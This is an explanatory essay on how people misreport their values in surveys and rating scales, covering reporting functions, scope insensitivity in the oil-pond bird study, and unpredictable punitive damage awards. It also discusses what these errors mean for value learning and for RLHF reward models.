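# Errors people make when rating their own values in surveys, and their effect on value learning

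## What a preference survey asks for and how a value learner reads it

Preference surveys ask people how much they value something and record the answer as a number or a choice. Courts and government agencies use the answers to put a price on oil spills and safety rules, health economists use them to compare treatments, and AI developers train their systems on similar answers. People often give numbers that do not match the values they hold. These errors matter little for finding out which option people like best, but a great deal for measuring how much more they like it.

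A person might rate saving one bird from an oil spill 6 out of 10 and saving a thousand birds 8 out of 10. The conclusions we can draw about this person's values depend on how much information a rating holds. The usual terms for describing this come from S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

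Ordinal information covers only which option is better. Ratings of 6 and 8 are therefore equivalent to ratings of 1 and 9, or 6 and 6.01, because the order is the same. Read this way, the ratings can be used to infer only that the person would rather save a thousand birds than one.

Interval information also includes how the gaps between options compare. Two ratings make only one gap, so suppose the person also rates repairing a playground 4. The gap between the playground and one bird is then as large as the gap between one bird and a thousand. Celsius temperatures work the same way. Their differences can be compared, but 8 degrees is not a third hotter than 6 degrees, because the zero point is a convention.

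Ratio information is how many times as good one option is as another, and it requires a true zero. If 0 on the survey means no value, saving a thousand birds, rated 8, is worth one and a third times as much as saving one bird, rated 6. The other 999 birds together add a third of the first bird's value. The ratio depends on which rating means no value. If the person had rated "no birds saved" at 5, the two options would be 1 and 3 points above it, and saving a thousand birds would be worth three times as much as saving one.

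The survey form does not show which reading is right. Stevens thought most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, researchers should not take averages on them, because an average is inaccurate to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He conceded that researchers who averaged anyway often got useful results.

### From a held value to a recorded number

Write v for the value the person holds. Faced with the question, the person forms a judgement of v, looks for the place on the scale that seems to fit, and marks it. The recorded number is

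r = h(v) + error

where h is the reporting function, the rule by which a person turns a felt value into a survey answer. Researchers usually do not know it, and it may differ from one person to the next. A face-value reading leaves h out and treats r as if it were v.

The economist Andrew Oswald introduced the idea in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function* (2008), in a dispute about money and happiness. Surveys in many countries find that reported happiness rises with income, but more and more slowly. Textbooks had begun to present this as proof that an extra dollar buys less happiness the richer one is. Oswald's objection takes two lines of calculus. Let q be income, v(q) true happiness and r(q) = h(v(q)) the report, leaving out error. Then

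r′(q) = h′(v) · v′(q)

r″(q) = h″(v) · v′(q)² + h′(v) · v″(q)

If happier people give higher numbers, h′ is positive, and the first line lets a researcher tell the direction of an effect from the reports. Because the second line has two terms, reports that flatten out (r″ below zero) may mean that happiness itself flattens out, or only that h does. Oswald gives the example of a person who gains the same happiness from every dollar but grows reluctant to mark the top of the scale.

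The bird ratings have the same ambiguity. One person might value the thousand birds a thousand times as much as the single bird and answer by the rule h(v) = 6 + ⅔ log₁₀ v. Another might value them one and a third times as much and answer by the rule h(v) = 6v. If the single bird has value v = 1, both people give ratings of 6 and 8. We could not distinguish them by asking the same two questions again, however many people like them we asked.

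Some quantities can be estimated even when h is unknown. Oswald points out that one is the rate at which a person would trade income against, say, a disability, because h′ appears in the effect of each and cancels when one effect is divided by the other. The direction of an effect can also be recovered, and often more than that. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recounts earlier work in which models that used only the order of wellbeing answers gave coefficients similar to those from models that assumed equal steps between answers. An unknown h is a problem for questions about curvature, such as how much more a thousand birds matter than one.

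For a full face-value reading, h has to be a straight line, and the same one for different people and at different times. *The comparability of subjective scales*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, sets out these conditions and tentatively concludes that answers to wellbeing questions meet them closely enough for practical use. It leaves open where the zero lies, so its defence covers interval readings but not ratios.

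Unlike the distortion from h, the error term can be reduced by averaging. A tired respondent may mark 7 today and 5 tomorrow. If such slips are independent and as likely to go up as down, averaging a hundred answers cuts the typical slip to a tenth of its size in a single answer. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997), notes that experimenters who study the senses rely on this when they ask one observer for the same judgement repeatedly. It works cleanly only for slips in the marking. If the judgement of v itself varies and h is curved, the average settles a little away from h(v). Averaging also does not remove systematic error. If a million people all squeeze large differences into two points, the average of their answers will be very precise but still squeezed. Baron defines a biased measure as one that fails to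 respond to things that should affect it, or responds to things that should not.

AI training data contain some evidence that rating errors are not simply noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 annotators (people who label data for AI developers) rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If the inconsistency were pure noise around a shared view, the two halves would have had similar averages. The gap does not prove that the less consistent annotators were wrong. They may hold more permissive views, and annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

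### The main question formats

Each format asks the person to do something different with v, and so brings its own h.

- A bounded rating asks for a mark on a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 for death and 100 for normal health.
- An unbounded magnitude estimate gives one item a number and leaves the top open: if saving one bird counts as 10, what number should saving a thousand get? The item with the fixed number is the modulus, and it supplies the unit.
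- Willingness to pay asks for the largest sum the person would give up to get the good. Some surveys turn this round and ask what payment the person would accept for losing it.
- A trade-off question asks for the quantity that makes two options equally good. In a person trade-off, the respondent might say how many patients cured of a mild illness would be as good as 10 cured of a severe one. An answer of 100 implies that the severe illness is ten times as bad. Other versions trade years of life, or a risk of death, against better health.
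- A pairwise choice asks only which of two options is better.

A single pairwise choice gives ordinal information. Magnitude estimates, payments and person trade-offs yield ratios, if the answers can be taken at face value. Ratings are harder to place between the two, since people who average them are already treating them as interval data. The format also changes the result. Baron reports that people place illnesses much further from death when they trade health against years of life or a risk of death than when they rate the same illnesses. He adds that this disagreement cannot by itself show which method is more accurate.

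### What a value learner does with the answers

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from their answers, choices or behaviour, and acts on the result. The philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed an early version in 2011. *Value Learning*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, describes a design in which the system has a pool of utility functions (rules that assign a number to every outcome) instead of a single one. The system assigns each function a probability based on what it has observed, then picks the action with the highest expected value across the pool. Such a system could consider both the thousandfold and the one-and-a-third readings of the bird ratings, while a learner that takes answers at face value rules out the thousandfold reading from the start.

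Other systems learn from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that the method assumes the person acts close to optimally, which fails for anyone still learning the task. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a more general difficulty. Behaviour results from a reward (what the person wants) together with a planner (how the person turns wants into actions), and the observer sees only their combined result. The paper concludes that favouring simple explanations is not enough to separate the two correctly. Survey answers pose the same problem, with v in place of the reward and h in place of the planner.

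The form of value learning in everyday commercial use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which outputs only a score for a piece of text. Finally, they train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as a correct sum. They still rely mainly on human judgements for qualities like tone, which no program can verify.

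Annotators could rate each response from 0 to 10, and some datasets work like that. More often they see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: comparisons are simple to collect, and they fit a ready-made statistical model of choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score u and sets

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

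When the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. In training, the developer starts with the choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

The model assumes that all annotators give a response the same single number and usually pick the response with the higher number. They make mistakes often when the numbers are close and rarely when they are far apart, and only the gap affects the chance of a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions more formally (preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference counts, and annotators have no individual effects) and notes that they often fail in practice. People can use the model without believing these assumptions literally.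 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, treats it as a local approximation and treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons.

The formula has no h. A pairwise choice avoids the 0–10 scale and its crowded top end, which is an advantage, but the resulting scores are still not amounts of value. Adding 100 to every u leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it by requiring the scores to sum to zero. By Stevens's test, scores with an arbitrary zero carry no ratio information, so a score of 4 does not mean that a response is twice as good as one that scores 2.

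Estimating the size of the gaps is a subtler problem, because the model infers how much better A is than B from how often people choose A. Suppose all hundred people in a survey would rather save a thousand birds than one, and all hundred would rather save two birds than one. Taken alone, each result pushes the estimated gap up without limit, so the formula does not distinguish 999 extra birds from one. It can estimate a gap only where people disagree or waver, and that estimate reflects how noisy their choices are as well as how much they care.

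### Misreports, false beliefs and missing values

Even a learner with the right formula may be working from a bad answer, and answers can be bad for different reasons. The person with the birds may value the thousand far more than the one but fail to express that on the scale. This is a misreport, in which the person has the value v but h distorts it. The best-known candidates for misreports are answers that barely change when the quantity grows enormously, a pattern researchers call scope insensitivity.

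A person may also report a preference accurately but be wrong about the facts behind it. For example, they may believe that the colony will replace a thousand lost birds by next spring. Baron separates fundamental values, the things a person ultimately cares about, from proxy values, which rest on beliefs about how to achieve those things. In his example of rescuing ten sea otters, he cares about their pain and about the ecosystem, but he does not know how otters die in an oil spill or whether that is worse than how they usually die. Better information can change such answers. Baron cites an experiment in which people who read summaries of the ecological importance of endangered species relied less on how much each animal resembled humans.

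A person may also have no settled value to report, and give a number because the form requires one. Some psychologists think this is normal, and that people construct their values when asked. Baron thought it was too early to conclude this, because someone who has to guess at missing facts may still have firm standards to apply to them. Ghafouri and colleagues treat how settled a preference is as a matter of degree, and accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one AI response is clearly better than another.

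It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a person misreported a value, held a false belief, or had no settled value. Changing the wording can shift both misreports and constructed preferences. Supplying facts is a better test for a false belief, and repeating the question months later is a better test for an absent value. The distinction matters because the cases need different remedies. Someone who knew h could work back from a misreport to v. Knowing h would not correct the mistake about the colony, because the recovered v would already contain it, and if a person has no settled value, there is no v to recover.

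## Answers that barely change when the quantity grows a hundredfold

When an answer barely changes as the quantity grows, the simplest explanation is that the person does not grasp how much larger the new quantity is. People can easily tell one bird from a thousand, but surveys also ask about millions of patients and billions of dollars, and many people misjudge numbers of that size.

*Estimating Large Numbers* (Landy, Silbert and Goldin, 2013) asked American adults to mark where numbers belong on a line between two fixed values, such as 1 thousand and 1 billion. If the line is a metre long, 1 million belongs one millimetre from the left end, since a billion is a thousand millions. About half the participants spaced the numbers correctly. Most of the rest put 1 million near the middle and spaced the other numbers evenly within each half, as if thousand, million and billion were equal steps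 in a count. The science magazine Nautilus reports that this group made up about 35% of participants, and cautions that the samples in the two experiments were not large.

A person with a logarithmic sense of number, for whom every multiplication by ten takes up the same distance, would also put 1 million in the middle. The two errors differ in where the other numbers go. On the metre-long line, the positions in centimetres would be:

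| Number | Correct | Equal steps between number words | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.05 | 25 | 45 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 million | 50 | 75 | 95 |

People who judge quantities by their number words, such as "million" and "billion", do well when the word stays the same. They can see that 800 million is far more than 2 million, but when the word changes, many treat 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Writing out the zeros does not help, according to Nautilus. A single formula would correct a logarithmic error, but if we applied it to one of these people who marks 500 million at 75 centimetres, we would wrongly conclude that they meant about 32 million.

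Researchers disagree about what people's marks on a number line reveal. Cohen and Quinlan (2017), in *The log-linear response function of the bounded number-line task*, argue that the curve in the marks is unrelated to how people represent quantity. Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024), in *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, reviewed many versions of the task and concluded that a shift from logarithmic to linear marking best explains the results. The mistake still seems to matter outside this task. Landy and colleagues also described imaginary political situations, and participants who relied on the number words tended to be more optimistic about policies that would achieve very little.

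However, trouble with number words cannot explain the best-known case of answers that barely change. That study used quantities of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000, which are all expressed in thousands. Even people who misplace a million usually space numbers correctly when the numbers share a number word.

### The bird study

The study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks what people would pay for things with no market price. It asked about ducks, geese and cranes that land on ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico and drown, though retellings usually describe seabirds caught in an oil spill. Respondents read about a proposed rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. They then stated the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices,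 to prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year, depending on the version they received.

Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected the government to use such surveys to calculate what it owed, so it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company did not influence the topics or the conduct of the studies, but William Desvousges recalled that the team was responding to a list of research ideas from Exxon. Desvousges also wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

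In 1991, 1,205 people filled in the questionnaire at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The researchers assigned about 400 of them at random to each number of birds. They then dropped 29% of the answers, mostly because the respondent gave no figure or gave $0 as a protest against the question. Among the rest, the mean payments were $80, $78 and $88, as later authors usually quote them, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

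Economists summarise results like these with an elasticity, which is 1 if payments rise in proportion to the quantity and 0 if they do not rise at all. Between the smallest and the largest number of birds it is

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

With an elasticity of 0.02, ten times as many birds raise the payment by about 5%.

Payments varied widely from person to person, so the true figure could be higher. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the smallest and largest groups runs from −$21 to $37. Even a difference of $37 would put the elasticity at only about 0.08. The researchers also estimated mean payments with statistical models that accounted for age, hunting and attitudes to the birds. Those estimates imply an elasticity of 0.04 or 0.09, depending on the model.

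A companion survey asked some people what they would pay to reduce the damage from small oil spills, and others what they would pay to reduce the damage from all spills, including small ones. The mean was $144 for small spills and $95 for all spills, although the larger programme should be worth at least as much as a part of it.

Baron reviews studies by other researchers that found larger responses, though still far from proportional ones. The elasticities in this table are calculated from the reported payments.

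| What people would pay for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing waterfowl deaths (Desvousges and colleagues) | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Preserving wilderness areas, yes-or-no question (McFadden) | 57 times | 34% | 0.07 |
| Preserving wilderness areas, open question (McFadden) | 57 times | 57% | 0.11 |
| Reducing the risk of road injury (Jones-Lee and colleagues) | 3 times | 20% | 0.17 |

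In the wilderness results, answers to yes-or-no questions were less sensitive to quantity than answers to open ones, and people would pay more for one area than for three areas that included it. Many economists had expected the yes-or-no question to work better, because the respondent only has to accept or refuse a stated price, as a shopper does.

### What people may be answering instead

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade proposed one explanation in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). On their account, a person who reads about thousands of dying birds pictures a single bird, perhaps exhausted and soaked in oil, and the feeling this arouses determines how much the person says they would pay. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number has little effect. They explained the punitive damages that jurors award in a similar way.

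Baron thinks this happens because people have a sense of how important a type of good is, regardless of how much of it is at stake, and look for a sum of money that matches. His evidence includes an experiment in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to express the seriousness of various kinds of death as a ratio to a standard sum of money. The standard was $10,000 for some people and $1 million for others. The two groups' ratios should have differed a hundredfold, but they were the same. People had apparently picked numbers that felt right for each kind of death and ignored the size of the standard.

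Kemp and Willetts found something similar in New Zealand. They asked people to rate public services ranging from state pensions, which cost NZ$4,314 million, to the national symphony orchestra, which cost NZ$8 million. One group rated each service's total value and another rated its value per dollar. A larger service may well have more total value, but its size is no reason to expect more value per dollar. But both sets of ratings rose with the service's budget to the same degree (a correlation of 0.55 with the logarithm of spending), so the two groups seem to have answered the same question.

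A third possibility is that people are paying for moral satisfaction. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested this in 1992, after finding that stated payments closely tracked how satisfying people thought it would be to contribute. Someone who answers this way may be accurately reporting how much they value taking part, which would depend little on the number of birds. Some respondents in the bird study may well have thought like this. After naming a sum, they could choose among several reasons for it, including that it was what their household usually gave to environmental causes. The researchers kept the sums named by those who chose that reason.

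Baron doubts that moral satisfaction explains much. He and Greene told some respondents that the size of the good was fixed, and that the project would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay their share of the cost. This should have stopped people from treating the payment as a donation, but their answers were no more sensitive to quantity. People are also insensitive to quantity when they only rate how important a programme is, with no payment to feel good about. The road-safety result also supports Baron's doubt, because people paying for a device that protects their own car are not giving to a good cause.

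This evidence does not favor Baron's explanation over the mental-picture explanation, because both predict that people will ignore the amount. Either way, a person's answer contains almost no information about how much more they value a larger quantity.

### Whether flat answers could be right

Defenders of contingent valuation reply that the bird study is unusual. One of the leading defenders, the economist Richard Carson, reviewed the comparisons in 1997 and found that most detected higher payments for larger quantities. Researchers had had a strong reason to check since 1993, when an expert panel convened by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, recommended that such surveys pass a scope test. In a scope test, separate groups value different amounts of damage and the researchers look for a difference.

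But a statistically significant difference can still be small. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that one of their comparisons, $59 for 2,000 birds against $71 for 200,000, would have been significant with about 1,000 people in each group, although its elasticity is 0.04. The most famous failure in the literature could therefore have counted as a pass with a bigger sample. A tally of passes shows that people usually notice quantity, but it is little evidence of how much weight they give it.

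Defenders also object to the use of separate groups. Boyle argues that respondents who see only one level of damage face a harder task than shoppers, who can compare alternatives. People do respond more when they can compare. Mitchell and Carson asked Americans about cleaning up the country's rivers and lakes in stages, and the average household would pay $93 to make the water fit for boating, another $70 for fishing and another $78 for swimming. Caviola et al. (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found that people who saw two charities side by side gave according to how much good each did for the money. They concluded that people care about cost-effectiveness but find it hard to judge for a single charity.

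This is good evidence that people hold values that a single question fails to bring out, but weaker evidence about the size of those values. A person who has just named a price for one quantity can see that the next should be higher, and may add whatever looks reasonable. People also tend to spread their answers over the range they are shown, as range-frequency theory (an account of how context affects ratings) predicts. The order of the questions matters too. Kahneman and Knetsch found that people would pay about as much for better rescue equipment as others would for a whole programme of disaster preparation that included it. But people who had just valued the whole programme would pay far less for the equipment. Their answers were consistent with each other, but the value they gave the equipment depended on what they had seen first.

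The most serious defence of flat answers is that they may be correct. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of these disputes, explains that the most a person will pay for something is the sum that would leave them exactly as well off as before. That sum need not rise in proportion to quantity, because further units may be worth less to the person and each further dollar may be harder to spare. For example, someone might badly want to save one wilderness area and care much less about saving a second, similar one.

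In the bird study, this defence needs an extreme assumption. If the stated amounts are accurate, preventing the first 2,000 deaths is worth $80 and preventing the next 198,000 is worth $8 in total, so an average bird in the second group is worth about a thousandth of one in the first. Unless respondents kept a small mental budget for wildlife, a shortage of money is unlikely to explain this, since half of them offered $25 a year or less. It is more plausible that they cared about the bird population rather than individual birds. The questionnaire put that population at 8.5 million, so even 200,000 deaths are only 2.4% of it. But someone who thought these losses too small to matter should have offered close to nothing to prevent any of them.

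Baron describes several tests of the defence that limited budgets keep payments down. A budget should not limit how much money people say they would accept to give something up, but those amounts also rise too little with quantity. In another experiment, Baron and Greene asked people how much they would pay per death prevented for a device that would prevent either 1 or 10 deaths per million drivers. The price per death was the same for both devices, which makes the second worth ten times as much as the first. People who gave a total payment valued the second device at much less than ten times the first. The two sets of answers cannot both reflect the same underlying values.

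Baron's explanation suggests that the price per death is not necessarily the right answer, even though it gives an elasticity of 1. If people match a sum of money to the importance of road deaths and ignore the number, they will give the same figure whether the question is about one death or ten, and whether it asks for a price per death or a total. The researcher then multiplies the price per death by ten, which makes the total look proportional to the number of deaths.

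### How large a response is enough

The NOAA panel did not say how large a response had to be, and no single figure would suit every good. For small changes in injury risk, the elasticity should be close to 1. Reducing the risk by 12 in 100,000 is worth about three times as much as reducing it by 4 in 100,000, as long as the payment is too small to strain the household's budget. The 20% increase in the road-safety study is much too small by this standard. A lower elasticity could be reasonable for similar wilderness areas, but it is hard to say how low.

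An adding-up test checks whether answers are consistent without requiring researchers to decide how much they should rise with quantity. One group says what it would pay for good A, a second what it would pay for good B if A were already in place, and a third what it would pay for both. The first two amounts should add up to roughly the third, however quickly the value of further units declines. Diamond, Hausman and Leonard ran a version of this test on wilderness areas. People who assumed that one area was already protected said they would pay as much to protect a second as others would pay to protect the first, and the same was true of a third area when two were protected. These answers imply that protecting all three should be worth about three times as much as protecting one, but people asked about all three would pay little or no more than people asked about one.

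This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that additional areas are worth less, because people did not value them less when asked about them separately. People may give inconsistent answers partly because they forget about other goods of the same kind. Baron and Greene asked about insurance for transplants and for expensive cancer treatment. Without a reminder of the full insurance package, people would pay $155 for both together, but a total of $180 when asked about each separately. With the reminder, the figures were $163 and $165. But forgetting other goods cannot explain why people ignore the number of birds in a single question.

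Economists still disagree about how to run and analyse adding-up tests. Desvousges, Mathews and Train published one in 2015, and John Whitehead criticised their analysis. Whitehead (2024) accepts that his criticism contained a mistake, but says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged. They also called 11 of his other choices mistakes, which he defends as mostly standard practice. The test's principle is clear, but its result can depend on how the analyst turns yes-or-no answers into an average payment.

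### When the belief is wrong and the value is not

In all these studies, people were told how much of the good was at stake. Outside an experiment, people often have to guess the quantity, and a bad guess can make it look as if they value a large quantity barely more than a small one.

Caviola et al. (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, asked people how much more good the most effective charities for the global poor do than the average one. Members of the public estimated 1.5 times, and experts estimated 100 times. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good, estimated 50 times.

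Suppose a donor values every life equally and believes, as the public does, that the best charity saves 1.5 times as many lives as an average one for the same donation. She therefore says that a donation to the best charity is worth 1.5 times as much. A researcher who trusts the experts knows that the best charity saves 100 times as many lives. If he assumes that she knows this too, he will calculate her elasticity as ln(1.5)/ln(100), or about 0.09, which matches the highest estimate from the bird study. He would conclude that she hardly cares how many people she saves, even though her elasticity is actually 1.

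Participants gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one when Caviola et al. informed them about the large difference in cost-effectiveness, which suggests that those who changed their giving cared about the number of lives. But Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found that donors held several misconceptions, about overhead costs and disaster relief among other things, and also that some donors were not motivated to give where their money would do the most good. Correcting beliefs will therefore change only some of the answers that barely vary with quantity.

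False beliefs could also have affected the bird study, even though respondents knew the number of birds. Some doubted that wire netting would work. The researchers dropped those who offered $0 for this reason, but the average still included people who had the same doubt and offered some money.

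## Rating on a scale with no upper limit and no agreed unit

People asked the same question about the same quantity still name very different sums of money. Some may care more than others, but people who care equally may also convert the same feeling into different sums. Dollars are a standard unit for buying and selling, but there is no standard rate for converting sympathy or outrage into dollars, so each person has to make one up.

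Psychologists encountered this problem in psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of its physical cause. In magnitude estimation, listeners hear a series of tones and give each a number for its loudness, with 0 meaning silence. These experiments show that loudness grows roughly as the cube root of sound energy, so a tone needs about eight times the energy to sound twice as loud.

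The experimenter usually supplies a modulus, such as 10 for the first tone, and different listeners then agree fairly well. Without a modulus, each listener picks their own. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives the example of two observers who rate the same item 200 and 10. If the first observer rates the next item 500, the second will probably rate it about 25. Both think it is two and a half times as intense as the first item, but the first observer's numbers are 20 times as large.

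### Separating the unit from the feeling

An answer on such a scale is the product of a private unit and a felt intensity, with some error. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(answer) = log(private unit) + log(felt intensity) + error

In terms of the reporting function, h is a straight line through zero, but its slope differs from person to person.

A juror who fines a company $1 million may have an outrage of 10 and a unit of $100,000 per point of outrage, or an outrage of 100 and a unit of $10,000. A researcher cannot tell which from one answer. Asking a thousand other jurors about the same case does not help, because each of them uses another unknown unit.

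A second answer from the same juror does help. If the juror fines another company $250,000, we can subtract one equation from the other:

log(1,000,000) − log(250,000) = log(first intensity) − log(second intensity) + difference in errors

If the juror used the same private unit for both ratings, dividing one by the other cancels it. Apart from error, the first case then felt four times as bad to the juror as the second. Further answers would show how large the errors are.

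However, we can't work out a juror's unit from that juror's answers alone, however many there are. A juror whose fines are always ten times as large as everyone else's may be using a larger unit or may be ten times as outraged. We can attribute the difference to the unit only if we assume that people feel about the same on average. This assumption is safe for loudness, unless someone is deaf, but riskier for values.

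Private units distort results most when researchers average the raw answers. If one person rates two causes 10 and 15, and another rates them 1,000 and 500, the averages are 505 and 257.5. The first cause seems almost twice as good because the second person's numbers are so much larger. Averaging the logarithms gives the two people equal weight, and the first cause comes out only 15% ahead.

A modulus prevents this only if people can relate it to what they are judging. Sunstein and colleagues doubt that jurors would learn much from hearing that $200 is right for a reckless act that did almost no harm, since most of their cases would be far worse. Working from a standard also takes effort. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman quote a participant in a loudness experiment who found it hard to multiply and divide loudnesses relative to a standard, and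 was happier putting each tone where it seemed to belong.

### The punitive damages study

American juries can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. An award of $0 has a clear meaning, but the scale has no natural upper limit, and the court doesn't give jurors a reference case with a fixed dollar value. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) therefore compares these awards to magnitude estimates made without a modulus. Exxon paid for this research, as it had for the bird study. It was fighting a huge punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* spill at the time, so it had an interest in showing that juries are erratic. The researchers wrote that Exxon bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions.

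The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. They wrote 10 cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Each case had one version with a medium-sized company and another with a large one. In four cases, the harm also varied between mild and severe, which made 28 versions in all. Each person judged one version of every case and was told to assume that the court had already awarded the customer $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third set the punitive damages in dollars.

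The researchers expected the three answers to build on one another. In what they call the outrage model, the company's behaviour arouses outrage. Outrage and the harm done together determine how much a person wants to punish, and the person then converts this wish into dollars, taking the size of the company into account. The results fit the model well:

| | Outrage rating | Punishment rating | Average award |
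|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm instead of mild | No change | Slightly higher | $1,171,251 instead of $727,599 |
| Large company instead of medium-sized | No significant change | No significant change | $1,009,994 instead of $526,398 |

People who wanted to punish a large company just as severely as a smaller one thought it would take more money to do so.

Demographic groups agreed almost perfectly about punishment. The researchers averaged the ratings of each of the 28 versions separately for men and women, for three ethnic groups, and for people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The median correlation between the groups' averages was .99. Women were a little harsher than men, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale, but ranked the versions in nearly the same order.

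Individuals may have disagreed even though the correlation between groups was .99, because averaging cancels out most personal differences and each group contained both strict and lenient people. The cases were also easier to put in order because their average punishment ratings varied widely, from about 0.5 to more than 5.

The researchers simulated juries by computer to find out how consistent their verdicts would be. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 people's answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this to get many sets of 28 verdicts, then compared the sets. The typical correlation between two sets was .87 for outrage and .89 for punishment, but only .42 for dollars. With juries of 30, the correlation for dollars rose to .80.

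In the version that people wanted to punish most, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. A company facing this lawsuit could pay 30 times as much with one jury as with another, even though both juries would probably give similar punishment ratings.

Juries' punishment ratings even predicted the public's preferred award better than juries' dollar awards did. Sunstein and colleagues defined the community's view as the median award of everyone who judged a version. The verdicts of dollar juries correlated .69 with this median, and those of punishment juries correlated .77. The researchers then fitted a curve to convert punishment ratings into dollars. In 25 of the 28 versions, converting a jury's rating gave a smaller error than asking the jury for a sum, and in the typical version the error fell by more than half. In one case with a median award of $1 million,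 the average error fell from $913,481 to $402,414.

This procedure makes awards more predictable but does not show that they are right. The community's median depends on the private units that people happen to have, so using it only replaces one jury's unit with a typical one. The shape of the curve also makes it hard to know how much worse one case is than another. Two of the versions involving large companies had average punishment ratings of 5.14 and 2.64, and typical awards of $2 million and $200,000, so the first case is about twice as bad by the ratings and ten times as bad by the dollars. Agreement among people does not show which scale is closer to the values they hold.

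### How much of the disagreement comes from private units

Many people know this study through *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences. He reports that the case itself explains 0.49 of the variance in punishment ratings, 0.51 in ranked dollar awards and 0.06 in raw dollar awards. These figures match those in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), but his sample size of 867 does not match the 899 in the researchers' own accounts.

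His selection is a little misleading, though, because it compares unranked punishment ratings with ranked dollar amounts. The table adds the missing figures and those from an earlier survey by Kahneman and Ritov, who asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum what they would pay to help with 37 environmental and other public problems.

| Share of variance explained by the case or problem | Answers as given | Logarithms | Ranks |
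|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage ratings | 0.29 | – | 0.42 |
| Punishment ratings | 0.49 | – | 0.58 |
| Punitive awards | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Payments for public problems | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Someone who knows the case can partly predict the rough size of the dollar award. On a logarithmic scale, the case explains 42% of the variance in awards, nearly as much as it explains in punishment ratings. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the award would be "completely unpredictable" to such a person is true only of the exact sum. Sunstein and colleagues accept a similar finding about real juries, whose awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but reply that defendants have to pay in dollars. Logarithms may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know how many times as bad one case is as another.

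The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the private units matter. Ranking each person's answers removes the unit completely, because multiplying all of someone's awards by ten leaves their order unchanged. Taking logarithms leaves the units in place, and mainly stops a few enormous awards from dominating the result. If the gain from logarithms to ranks comes entirely from removing the units, then removing them cuts the total variance in log awards to 0.42/0.51, or 82% of what it was. The other 18% comes from differences in people's general level. Since the cases explain 42% of the variance, people's disagreement about the same case makes up the remaining 58%, and the share of it due to their general level is

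0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.3

The same calculation also gives about 0.3 for the punishment ratings and about 0.7 for the payments. It is approximate, because ranking also evens out how widely each person spreads their answers, and answers of $0 have no logarithm. Even so, private units seem to explain most of the disagreement about payments and much less of the disagreement about punitive awards. Many jurors who award different sums also seem to disagree about which cases are worse, or to answer inconsistently.

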